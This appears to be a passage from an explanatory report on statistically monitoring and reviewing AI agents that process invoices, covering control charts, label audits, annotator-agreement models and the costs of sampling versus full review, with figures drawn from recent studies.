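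Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model did 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times, with random sampling switched off where the model allowed it. If p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeed, the consistency of a task is

(2p̂ − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 when all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 when four succeed, and 0.04 when three do. Consistency was low for all the models and had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Most models still performed well when the researchers made a fifth of their tool calls fail. Rewording the request without changing its meaning hurt performance more, at least on the research tasks, which is another reason to be wary of rewriting prompts.

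An agent can be inconsistent from run to run and still have a stable error rate, just as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses is very predictable even though each toss is not. If an agent processes 1,000 invoices a day and each has a 3% chance of going wrong, rerunning the day's work will produce about 30 errors again, mostly on different invoices. If the same 30 invoices always go wrong, a rerun changes nothing. The p-chart looks the same in both cases, provided that the mix of invoices doesn't change, but repeating the work and voting on the results can help only with errors that vary between runs.

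In a small check, *STALE* (2026), which tests whether agents notice that stored information is out of date, ran a fixed set of questions five times. Scores on particular skills varied between runs, but overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.7 to 4.7 percentage points. None of these experiments followed an agent over weeks of real work, so they measure the common causes of variation and leave out most of the special causes.

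### Models that change under the same name

It is harder to know how often a model changes when its name doesn't. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites a well-known 2023 study by Chen and others as evidence that ChatGPT's behaviour drifted without a change of version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues object in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the study compared explicitly different versions.

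Their own method is much simpler than a benchmark. They sent a model the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible first tokens of its answer. These probabilities fluctuate around an average, so they compared the averages from one 24-hour window with those from the next. They did this for 189 endpoints (the addresses at which providers offer particular models) over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 a year for each endpoint, which is about one every 14 months. Almost all were in models whose weights are public and which other companies host, and none were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

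Nobody confirmed the changes, as two providers declined to give details and two others didn't reply. The researchers set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, so they probably missed some small changes. A changed probability also doesn't mean the work is worse, since the method could detect a single step of further training in laboratory tests. But at about 14 cents a year for each endpoint, it is a cheap way to learn that something has changed. The manager could then have her staff read 200 invoices a day instead of 50 until she knows whether the error rate has moved. She would first have to check that her endpoint supplies the probabilities, because only 23% of those that Chauvin's team could reach on one large marketplace did.

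### When the chart's assumptions fail

The limits of a p-chart assume one constant error rate and independent errors. A change in the mix of work, such as a larger share of hard tasks, is enough to break the first assumption. If agents get 11% of new suppliers' invoices wrong, and those invoices grow from a fifth of the work to two fifths, the overall error rate rises from 3% to 5% and the chart will soon signal.

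A stratified chart avoids this by plotting each group separately. If her staff read 40 invoices a day from new suppliers and 160 from established ones, the limits are 11 errors for new suppliers and six for established ones. If the agents' error rate on established suppliers doubles from 1% to 2%, the separate chart signals in about ten days, whereas a single combined chart would need nearly 50. Separate charts also produce more false alarms, roughly one every 175 working days from the established suppliers alone. With ten groups of 20 invoices, the charts would be close to useless, which was part of Raczynski's complaint about software.

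Clustered errors are harder to handle because there may be no obvious groups to separate. Suppose the agents' true error rate drifts from day to day around 3%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, perhaps because invoices from the same few suppliers tend to arrive together. The daily results then vary about 1.7 times as much as the p-chart allows for, and about one ordinary day in 20 has 14 or more errors. The manager can estimate this ratio from her records by dividing the standard deviation of the daily rates by √(p(1 − p)/n). She can then multiply the distance from the average to each limit by the ratio, which raises her upper limit to 9.3%, or 19 errors. She gets fewer false alarms, but would need about eight days instead of three to notice that the error rate had doubled. Before widening the limits, she should look for a reason for the extra variation, because widening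 them means accepting its cause as normal.

Frequent updates leave too little data to set accurate limits. If the team changes the instructions every week, each version produces about 1,000 reviewed invoices, and an estimate of the 3% error rate could easily come out at 2% or 4%. With an estimate of 2%, the manager would investigate at ten errors and get a false alarm about every 12 days. With an estimate of 4%, she would wait for 17 errors and might take more than ten days to notice that the rate had doubled. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that any fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift.

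The team can reduce the problem by making fewer, larger changes and testing each one beforehand. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends automatic gates that block a new model version until it passes the customer's own tests. Running the old and new versions on the same 200 past invoices is also more sensitive than comparing results from two different weeks, because the invoices are equally hard for both versions. This test can't show how either version will handle a form that nobody has seen yet.

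If reviewers miss a fifth of the wrong invoices, the chart shows an error rate of 2.4% instead of 3%. This does little harm as long as they keep missing the same share. But if the true error rate doubles in the same week that a less careful clerk takes over and catches only 40% of errors, the chart will still show 2.4%. A separate chart of how many planted errors the clerks find would reveal the drop in detection and give reason to doubt the first chart.

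Model reviewers might provide more data. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a model's judgements with a small number of human ones. In one simulation, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, which was about 30 steps sooner than the comparison method but still about 220 steps after the error rate passed that level.

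### Stable and still not good enough

The limits on a control chart are calculated from a process's past performance, not from the performance anyone requires. Minitab's *Example of P Chart* shows unanswered calls at a call centre over 21 days. No day falls outside the limits, so the process is stable, even though an average of 9.57% of calls go unanswered. Conversely, if agents' error rate jumps about between 0.1% and 0.5%, it is unstable, but nobody would mind if the errors were misspelled street names.

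Suppose the directors will accept errors in no more than 1% of invoices. A process with a stable 3% error rate fails that target in the long run, but on about one day in 17 a sample of 200 will contain two errors or fewer and seem to meet it. If the manager asks the engineer what he did right that day and has him do more of it, she is again adjusting a stable process in response to chance, as in the funnel experiment.

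## What spot checks achieve in data annotation and office work

A process can be stable for years at an error rate that is too high, so the manager also needs to know whether spot checks ever lower the rate. Data annotation and office work have long relied on spot checks. In data annotation, people label items, for example by naming the object in a photograph, so that developers can train or test AI models. In office work, people process claims, payments and records. Both resemble what the invoice agents do when they assign a cost to an account.

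### Ways to check labels

The company mixes known-answer items, whose correct labels it already has, into the ordinary work and estimates each worker's accuracy from the share the worker gets right. Planting errors for reviewers to find uses the same idea. Known answers can also be used to select workers. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), 230 people took a qualifying test in marking errors in text, and the researchers kept 50.

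The method depends on an accurate answer key. Suppose the manager tests agents that get 3% of invoices wrong against a key in which 5% of the entries are wrong. In 1,000 known invoices, the agents will be marked wrong on about 48 because of errors in the key and on about 28 because of their own mistakes. The better the agents are, the larger the share of their recorded failures caused by errors in the key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 152 apparent failures by AI models on physics questions from public sources. Only four were the models' own errors, and the rest came from flawed questions or faulty grading.

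A company can check labels without an answer key by having several people label the same item and comparing their answers. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) collected five labels per item and dropped unreliable workers until the others agreed well enough. This removes careless workers, but it may also remove someone who was right and outnumbered.

When labels differ, an expert can adjudicate. This takes little of the expert's time because they see only the disputed items, but they never see mistakes that nobody disputed. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators marked sentences that reveal something about the speaker, such as being a vegetarian. The labels they applied were nearly always right, but for most kinds of label they missed many of the sentences that should have had one, often about half. An expert found this by reviewing cases chosen for disagreement, so the count would still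 leave out any sentence that both the annotators and the model had overlooked. Only an audit of randomly chosen items, including those nobody has questioned, can give the error rate of the whole set.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

The simplest agreement statistic is the share of items to which two people give the same label. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually divide the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Goel and colleagues adapted this formula to compare models. Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each person uses each label, while Krippendorff's alpha uses how often the whole group uses each label.

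A low kappa doesn't prove that reviewers are inaccurate, because kappa also depends on how common errors are. Suppose two clerks each recognise 80% of wrong invoices and reject 2% of good ones, independently of each other. If 3% of invoices are wrong, the clerks give the same verdict on 95.24% of invoices. But each accepts about 96% of invoices, so chance alone would produce 91.70% agreement, and kappa is only 0.43. If half of the invoices were wrong, the same two clerks would have a kappa of 0.63.

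High agreement between annotators doesn't prove that they are right. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing. With only two possible labels, a pair who always chose the wrong one would have perfect agreement. Milder cases have occurred in their field, where annotators looking for names in a text all overlooked the same difficult ones.

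The manager's clerks could easily do the same. Suppose 5% of invoices are from couriers, and the agents book them under travel when the company's rules require postage. If a former colleague taught both clerks that travel is correct, and the clerks make no other mistakes, they will agree on every invoice. Kappa will be 1, but 5% of the accepted entries will be wrong.

### The Dawid and Skene model

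Agreement statistics also treat all annotators alike, although some are better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their example was patient records taken by several doctors.

It is easiest to begin with error rates that are known. Suppose that 20% of a batch of invoices are wrong, and that three clerks judge each one. The numbers are from an example by Passonneau and Carpenter:

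| Clerk | Rejects a wrong invoice | Rejects a good invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 75% | 40% |
| Ben | 65% | 30% |
| Clara | 90% | 20% |

Anna and Ben reject an invoice and Clara accepts it. If the invoice is wrong, Clara has made one of her rare misses. The probability that an invoice is wrong and gets these three verdicts is

0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975,

and the probability that it is good and gets them is

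0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

Dividing the first by the sum of the two gives an 11% chance that the invoice is wrong, even though two of the three clerks rejected it.

In practice the manager doesn't know the figures in the table. The model estimates them together with the answers:

1. Take the majority verdict on each invoice as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each clerk's verdicts with the provisional answers to estimate how often that clerk rejects wrong invoices and good ones. Estimate the share of wrong invoices too.
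3. Put these estimates into the calculation above, which gives each invoice a new probability of being wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting each invoice by its probability, until the figures stop changing.

Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". A clerk who rejects good and bad invoices at the same rate has no influence on the result. A clerk who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right, because the model learns to reverse that clerk's verdicts. But if too many clerks are nearly always wrong, the model can't tell which verdicts are correct. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced labels for the meanings of 45 words. It assigned high certainty to most labels, including those for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. The crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much as the trained annotators' work.

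That certainty depends on the model's assumption that the clerks' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. If all three clerks accept courier fees under travel, step 1 records those invoices as good, step 2 finds no mistakes, and step 3 confirms the answers with complete certainty. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes the fault as counting one shared failure as several independent pieces of evidence. A few courier invoices with known answers would expose the shared mistake, if whoever wrote the answers knew the rule.

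Labels from language models have this weakness too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), then gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the Dawid and Skene model did about as well as a simple majority vote on four sets of questions, ranging from 1.3 percentage points worse to 0.8 better. On 51 items all nine judges were wrong, so no way of combining their votes could have helped. (For 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the official label, so the judges may not have been clearly wrong.)

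### How many labels are wrong

Audits of published data sets have found many errors that earlier checks missed. *SALUS* (2026) examined BIRD, a benchmark in which a model has to turn a question into a database query. The researchers checked a random 200 of its 1,534 tasks by hand and found 68 wrong, or 34%. BIRD's own team had also reviewed the tasks by hand, but the update it published in November 2025 changed only 21 of those 68.

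Automated audits can miss more errors than human reviewers do. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports on a large collection of scanned documents that people had indexed for litigation. Human reviewers found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. A common automated method estimated 2% to 6% and found at most 23% of the wrong labels. It trains a model on the existing labels and flags those to which the model assigns a low probability, so it can miss a mistake that people made consistently, because the model learns it. The human review, however, took seven annotators about two years.

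Error rates also depend on how the items were chosen. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) compared the labels of 30,908 ImageNet photographs with later corrections, and 8.09% differed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts the share of wrong labels at 36% for ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to get wrong. Choosing items that models fail also collects faulty ones, as it did with the SWE-bench problems that OpenAI audited. The same will happen if the manager builds her set of known invoices from those where the agents disagreed with the recorded entries.

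### Annotators who use language models

Overlapping labels are worth less if the annotators get them from the same source, such as a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from paid online workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen signs that workers were using language models, and most of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign.

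Completion time may be a poor guide to whether someone used an AI model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short opinion survey on two platforms and recorded participants' copying and pasting. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using a model, and 84% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The suspected users took about ten minutes and the others about six, although that difference could be due to chance. A simple reading question distinguished the groups better. Only 67% of the suspected users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others, even though every model the researchers tried could answer it. The suspected users may have used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest. The study was a survey, not a labelling job, and nobody knows for certain who used a model.

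If three of five annotators paste in answers from the same model, that model's answers count as three votes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured a similar effect by openly showing people a model's suggestions. Groups of five annotators chose themes for quotes from community discussions. Without suggestions, the groups unanimously chose 8% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With those labels highlighted on the screen, they unanimously chose 38%. The suggestions didn't make the annotators faster.

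The researchers then scored GPT-4 against the majority's labels on a scale from 0 to 1. It got 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had read its suggestions, though its work was the same in both cases. The themes were a matter of judgement, so the first set of labels wasn't necessarily more accurate. If the manager's clerks confirm the agents' account codes and she then uses the confirmed codes as known answers, she will overestimate the agents in the same way. The clerks should code those invoices without seeing the agents' entries.

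### Two counts of errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, is an unusually clear case of a random sample giving a misleading answer. Experts wrote the problems for the research organisation Epoch AI, and other experts reviewed each one. Announcing the benchmark in *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported that second reviews of a random subsample had found errors requiring correction in about one problem in 20, and said they were expanding the reviews to reduce that rate.

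In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged "fatal errors" in about a third of the problems, and that people still had to check the flags. Epoch released a new version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* says that this version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

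The two counts may define an error differently. The first covers errors that a second reviewer thought needed correcting, and the second covers problems that Epoch corrected or removed, which could include minor fixes. Epoch gives no definition in either place. But the "fatal" errors alone came to about a third, more than six times the early estimate.

The benchmark had also grown, but that is unlikely to explain the higher error rate. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a version from late November 2024 had 180 problems. If only 5% of those (nine) were wrong, 119 of the 120 problems that Epoch later added to the three main tiers would have to be wrong. Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation. The announcement doesn't give the size of the subsample, but if 42% of problems were wrong, a random sample of 20 would include at most one wrong problem less than once in 3,000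 tries.

The most likely explanation is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. If the true rate was 42% and they reported 5%, they caught about 12% of the faulty problems. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days to solve, so a reviewer who read the author's solution without solving the problem independently could easily have accepted the same mistake. A larger sample would only have given a more precise estimate of how many errors such reviewers notice.

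The models' answers had given some warning. In January 2026 Epoch discovered that it had misstated one of the public problems, and that several models had been correctly answering the problem as written. When several agents give the same answer to a known item and it is marked wrong, the manager should check the key before blaming them.

### Quality checks in outsourced office work

Companies that pay another firm to process claims or enter data usually sample the finished cases. Each week, a quality analyst picks a few cases per worker, at random or because they look risky, and scores them against a checklist. A serious error, such as paying the wrong person, fails the whole case, while a missing note only lowers the score. The worker sees the score and can dispute it. From time to time, several analysts score the same cases and compare results to keep their scoring consistent.

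The contract sets the lowest acceptable accuracy, and often a price reduction for missing it. It makes a large difference whether accuracy is measured per field or per case. Suppose a case has 20 fields and workers fill in each one correctly 99.5% of the time, independently. The firm can truthfully report 99.5% accuracy even though nearly one case in ten has a mistake. A customer who cares about whole cases should have the contract set the minimum accuracy per case.

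Checking a few cases a week is a poor way to judge any one worker. If an analyst reads 20 of each worker's cases a month, a worker who gets 5% of cases wrong has a 36% chance of a perfect score, while one who gets 1% wrong has an 18% chance of losing points. A firm that pays bonuses on monthly scores is partly rewarding luck, as in Deming's bead demonstration. The scores are more useful for finding errors that many workers make.

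### Errors in US food assistance

Firms seldom publish such scores, but some governments do. In the United States, states run the food assistance programme SNAP, deciding who qualifies and how much each household gets. They review a random sample of cases every month, and federal reviewers repeat some of the reviews. The resulting error rate is a share of the money paid, so large mistakes count for more than small ones, unlike in the manager's count of wrong invoices. Overpayments and underpayments are added together instead of cancelling out, so paying one household $50 too much and another $50 too little counts as $100 of error.

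The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025) put the national rate at 10.93% for the 2024 fiscal year and stressed that it does not measure fraud. USDA (2026) gives 10.62% for 2025, or $10.1 billion. Congress set the threshold at 6%. States at or above it already had to submit a plan to deal with the causes of their errors, but the national rate remained far above the threshold despite both the measurement and the plans.

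One weakness is delay. USDA published the 2024 rates in late June 2025, with only about three months left in the next fiscal year. States see the results of their own reviews earlier, but they have had limited reason to act on them because the federal government has paid for the benefits whether or not the amounts were right.

A law passed in 2025 changes that. States with a rate of 6% or more will pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of their benefits, in most cases from October 2027. According to Grocery Dive, they can at first choose whether their 2025 or 2026 rate counts. For a state that pays out $1 billion a year, that would be $50 million to $150 million. APHSA (2026), which represents the state agencies, notes that the 2025 figures mostly reflect work done before the law, so the small fall that year is not evidence that the penalties work.

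The penalties may also affect the measurement. A state whose true rate is close to 6% could be measured above or below that threshold by chance, and so owe $50 million or nothing. States review their own samples, so the reviewers now work for a government that gains a great deal if they find fewer errors. The repeated federal reviews guard against this, and the manager would need a similar check if the team that maintains the agents also did the sampling.

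### How workers and agents respond to checks

Checks can improve results without improving anyone's work. Keeping 50 of 230 applicants should raise label quality because the weakest applicants never do the job. The invoice team's tests for new models work the same way.

Checks can also make people more careful. Suppose an online worker guesses between two labels, one item in 20 has a known answer, and the platform removes anyone who misses three of those. The guesser will last about 120 items on average, so guessing doesn't pay for long. Checks don't have this effect on an agent, which has no wages to lose. As long as it can't tell which invoices the manager will check, it works the same way whether she reads 1% of them or half. She could add a warning about inspections to its instructions, but she would have to test that like any other change to the prompt.

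A control can stop some people from taking a shortcut without making them interested in the task. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting in a survey on Mechanical Turk, suspected use of language models fell from 84% of participants to perhaps 28%. But 29% of the responses were now plainly poor, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

People can also learn from a correction. A clerk who hears that courier fees belong under postage will probably remember it next week. An agent normally starts the next invoice with the same model and instructions, so correcting one entry doesn't change how it handles the next. Someone has to change the instructions or save the correction where later runs will read it. The change then reaches every copy of the agent at once, unlike a memo to a department of clerks.

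An agent that keeps no memory between runs can't recognise an invoice it has seen before, so the manager can test every new version with the same known invoices, whereas a clerk would soon remember them. But the engineer can still adjust the agent's instructions until those particular invoices pass, so the manager should keep some invoices hidden from him and replace them from time to time.

A correction also helps more when the engineer hears of the error sooner. National SNAP figures take about nine months to appear. If the clerks' findings about the form with two dates took that long to reach the engineer, the agents would enter roughly 3,750 more wrong dates in the meantime.

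## What sampling, full review and a better process cost

Under Deming's all-or-none rule, the manager should have people read every invoice, because at an error rate of 3%, full review cuts the daily cost from $6,000 to $4,000 if the reviewers miss nothing. If her clerks find 70% of the wrong invoices, which is closer to what inspectors achieve, full review cuts the daily cost only to $5,800 and is barely worth doing.

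### Four policies compared

The other figures are still 1,000 invoices a day, $4 for each review and $200 for each escape. For now, suppose that the clerks never reject a good invoice and that correcting a wrong one costs nothing. If they read all 1,000 invoices, the reviews cost $4,000. The clerks catch 21 of the 30 wrong invoices, and the nine they miss cost $1,800.

The table compares this with cheaper kinds of review, before and after the engineer fixes the form that has two dates. The fix removes 20 of the 30 daily errors.

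| Policy | Daily cost at 3% | Still wrong | Daily cost at 1% | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read none | $6,000 | 3% | $2,000 | 1% |
| Read 50 | $5,990 | 2.9% | $2,130 | 0.97% |
| Read 50, and the rest if the clerks find two or more wrong | $5,940 | 2.3% | $2,250 | 0.93% |
| Read all | $5,800 | 0.9% | $4,600 | 0.3% |

Before the fix, the choice of policy hardly affects the cost. Full review takes 50 hours of reading and saves only $200 a day compared with no review, as much as preventing one wrong invoice would save. After the fix, the manager can stop reviewing and have ten wrong invoices a day, about as many as full review left before the fix, at roughly a third of the cost.

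The $2,000 doesn't include the cost of the improvement. If the fix takes $5,000 of the engineer's time, the saving of $3,800 a day covers it in two days. The company would have to spend about $950,000 a year on the improvement before full review of the old process became cheaper. But the form is unusually easy to improve.

### When full review pays for itself

If the clerks read a fraction f of the invoices and find a share s of the wrong ones they read, the average cost per invoice is

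f × k1 + p × k2 × (1 − f × s) = p × k2 + f × (k1 − s × p × k2),

where k1 is the cost of a review and k2 the cost of an escape. The cost is still lowest at one end of the range, but the threshold above which people should read everything is now

k1/(s × k2).

For the invoices this is 4/(0.7 × 200), or about 2.9%, which is only slightly below the agents' 3%. With perfect reviewers it would be 2%.

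SPC for Excel illustrates the rule for perfect reviewers with a card game in which clubs are defects and each player needs 15 good cards. If an inspection costs $1 and a repair costs $10, checking every card costs about $20 on average and checking none costs about $43. If an inspection costs $2 and a repair costs $5, checking every card costs about $40 and checking none costs about $29. By the formula above, checking would also lose money in the first case if the inspector caught fewer than 40% of the clubs.

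The manager's decision is almost as sensitive. Full review stops saving money if an escape costs less than $190 or if the clerks find fewer than 67% of the wrong invoices, and she is unlikely to know either figure that precisely. But a wrong choice this close to the threshold costs little. If the clerks find 60%, full review costs $6,400 a day, $400 more than reading nothing.

False rejections can easily use up the $200 saving. If the clerks reject 5% of the good invoices and each one needs a second look that costs $4, that adds $194 a day. If they reject 2%, but each rejection delays a payment and costs $20, that adds $388 a day, and reading nothing becomes cheaper.

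The cost of an escape makes the most difference to the ranking:

| Cost of an escape | 3% wrong, read none | 3% wrong, read all | 1% wrong, read none | 1% wrong, read all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $1,500 | $4,450 | $500 | $4,150 |
| $200 | $6,000 | $5,800 | $2,000 | $4,600 |
| $1,000 | $30,000 | $13,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| $10,000 | $300,000 | $94,000 | $100,000 | $34,000 |

If an escape costs more than about $570, the manager should improve the process and still have people read everything. Above $4,000, the old process with full review costs less than the improved process without review, though improving the process and reviewing everything costs much less than either. She should do this calculation separately for risky groups such as changed bank details, because rare, severe losses don't show up in an average. If her clerks' detection rate fell to 50% after the improvement because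 errors had become rarer, full review would pay only if an escape cost more than $800.

### The value of early warning

Reading fifty invoices a day as a precaution costs more when reviewers miss errors. After the fix, the net cost is $130 a day, compared with $100 if reviewers caught every error.

Suppose again that a new version of the model raises the error rate from 1% to 9%, and that going back to the old version would save $16,000 a day. If nobody reads any invoices, the manager hears of the problem from suppliers, perhaps after 15 working days. If her clerks read fifty invoices a day and she investigates whenever they find three or more wrong, she learns of the problem in 1.6 days on average, even though the clerks miss 30% of the errors. Learning of it 13.4 days sooner saves about $214,000.

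A year of sampling costs $32,500. Her rule also gives a false alarm about every 190 working days, and having the clerks read the rest of the batch each time adds about $3,000 a year. The sample therefore pays for itself if a change this bad happens more than once in six years. Ignoring false alarms, the general condition is

r × D × L > n × (k1 − s × p × k2),

where r is the chance on any day that the process deteriorates, D is how many days sooner the sample reveals it, L is the loss avoided per day, and n is the number of invoices read.

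The sample is worth much less as a warning of small changes in the error rate. If the rate rises only from 1% to 2%, the manager learns of it about three days before the suppliers complain, which saves about $6,000. The warning also has a higher net cost when the agents make fewer errors. At an error rate of 3%, it has no net cost, because fifty reviews save $10 more than they cost.

SPC for Excel advises companies to base how often they inspect on how often the supplier delivers. Agents deliver all day, so the manager might go by how often somebody changes them. She could have the clerks read 200 invoices on the day after an update and 20 on other days. With one update every 20 working days, that averages 29 a day instead of 50. She would see a jump to 9% at once, because the clerks would find about 13 wrong invoices instead of one or two. But she would be slower to notice unannounced changes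 than if the clerks read 50 invoices every day.

### When work outgrows the reviewers

These calculations all assume the manager can buy as many reviews as she likes at $4 each. The best evidence on what happens when she can't comes from software.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, at a company that set out in June 2025 to double its output per engineer. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and accounted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by about half. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests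 to handle.

People responded by reviewing a smaller share of the work, and less thoroughly. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Automated review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%.

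The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and the researchers had no data on undiscovered defects or on incidents. They can't say whether the 32% of changes that no person reviewed contained more errors than the rest.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the current year might be using AI privately. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers recorded 180% more code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

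Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, including review. In their model, the output of one stage is a poor substitute for human effort at the next. Using values they estimated from autocomplete, they find that even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if people did no more work at that stage. The model is highly simplified, and they didn't measure review time, so other human tasks may be holding back releases as much as review does.

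They didn't count defects either, and could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them.

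Reviewing everything quickly can catch more errors than reviewing a sample carefully. Suppose the manager's volume doubles to 2,000 invoices a day, 60 of them wrong, but her clerks still have 50 hours. They can read half of the invoices for three minutes each, or all of them for 90 seconds each. If finding an error is like the random search described earlier, a clerk who finds 70% of errors in three minutes finds 45% in 90 seconds. Reading half would then catch 21 wrong invoices, and reading all of them would catch 27. This applies to errors visible on the page. To catch a wrong account code, a clerk has to look up the order, and with only 90 seconds she may skip that step and catch none of these errors.

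### Cheaper review by models

A model can read every invoice and pass only the suspicious ones to a clerk. Suppose it costs nine cents per invoice and does as well as the Claude models that reviewed patches to Django, which caught 41% of the wrong patches and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Of the day's 1,000 invoices, it would flag about 12 wrong ones and 87 good ones. The model costs $90 and the clerks' review of the flagged invoices about $400. If the clerks recognise 70% of the wrong invoices they see, they catch between eight and nine, and the wrong invoices that get through cost about $4,280. The total is about $4,770, or $1,030 less than having people read everything, but more than twice as many wrong invoices get through.

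About 12% of the flagged invoices are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. The first figure is far above the 2.9% threshold and the second is below it, so the clerks should read all of the flagged invoices and only a sample of the others.

With this arrangement, review saves money whenever the error rate is above 0.8%. It would still be worth having after the engineer's fix, but would save only about $110 a day. Most of its fixed cost is the time clerks spend on good invoices that the model wrongly rejects. Halving those false rejections would lower the threshold to about 0.5%, while making the model free would lower it only to about 0.6%.

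Model reviewers are also improving quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The best model, Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before the change was merged and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The 64.2% figure is the better guide to what a model adds to human review. Results were up to 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the project.

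These figures can't simply replace the 41% in the calculation, because Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms and every change they used contained a known bug. They also cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received a model's review found a larger number of minor problems but not of serious ones, and saved no time.

Better detection can also cost more than it saves. In one of their comparisons, making a model reason for longer raised its detection rate from 36% to 57% but multiplied the cost by 23. If the shorter review cost five cents an invoice, the longer one would add about $1,110 a day. It would flag about six more wrong invoices, and the clerks would recognise four or five of them, saving about $880. If the shorter review cost one cent an invoice, the longer one would add only $222 and would be worth it. The manager might do better to rewrite the reviewer's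 instructions first, since prompts that encouraged the models to explore more of the code improved detection by up to 5.8% for 10% more money.
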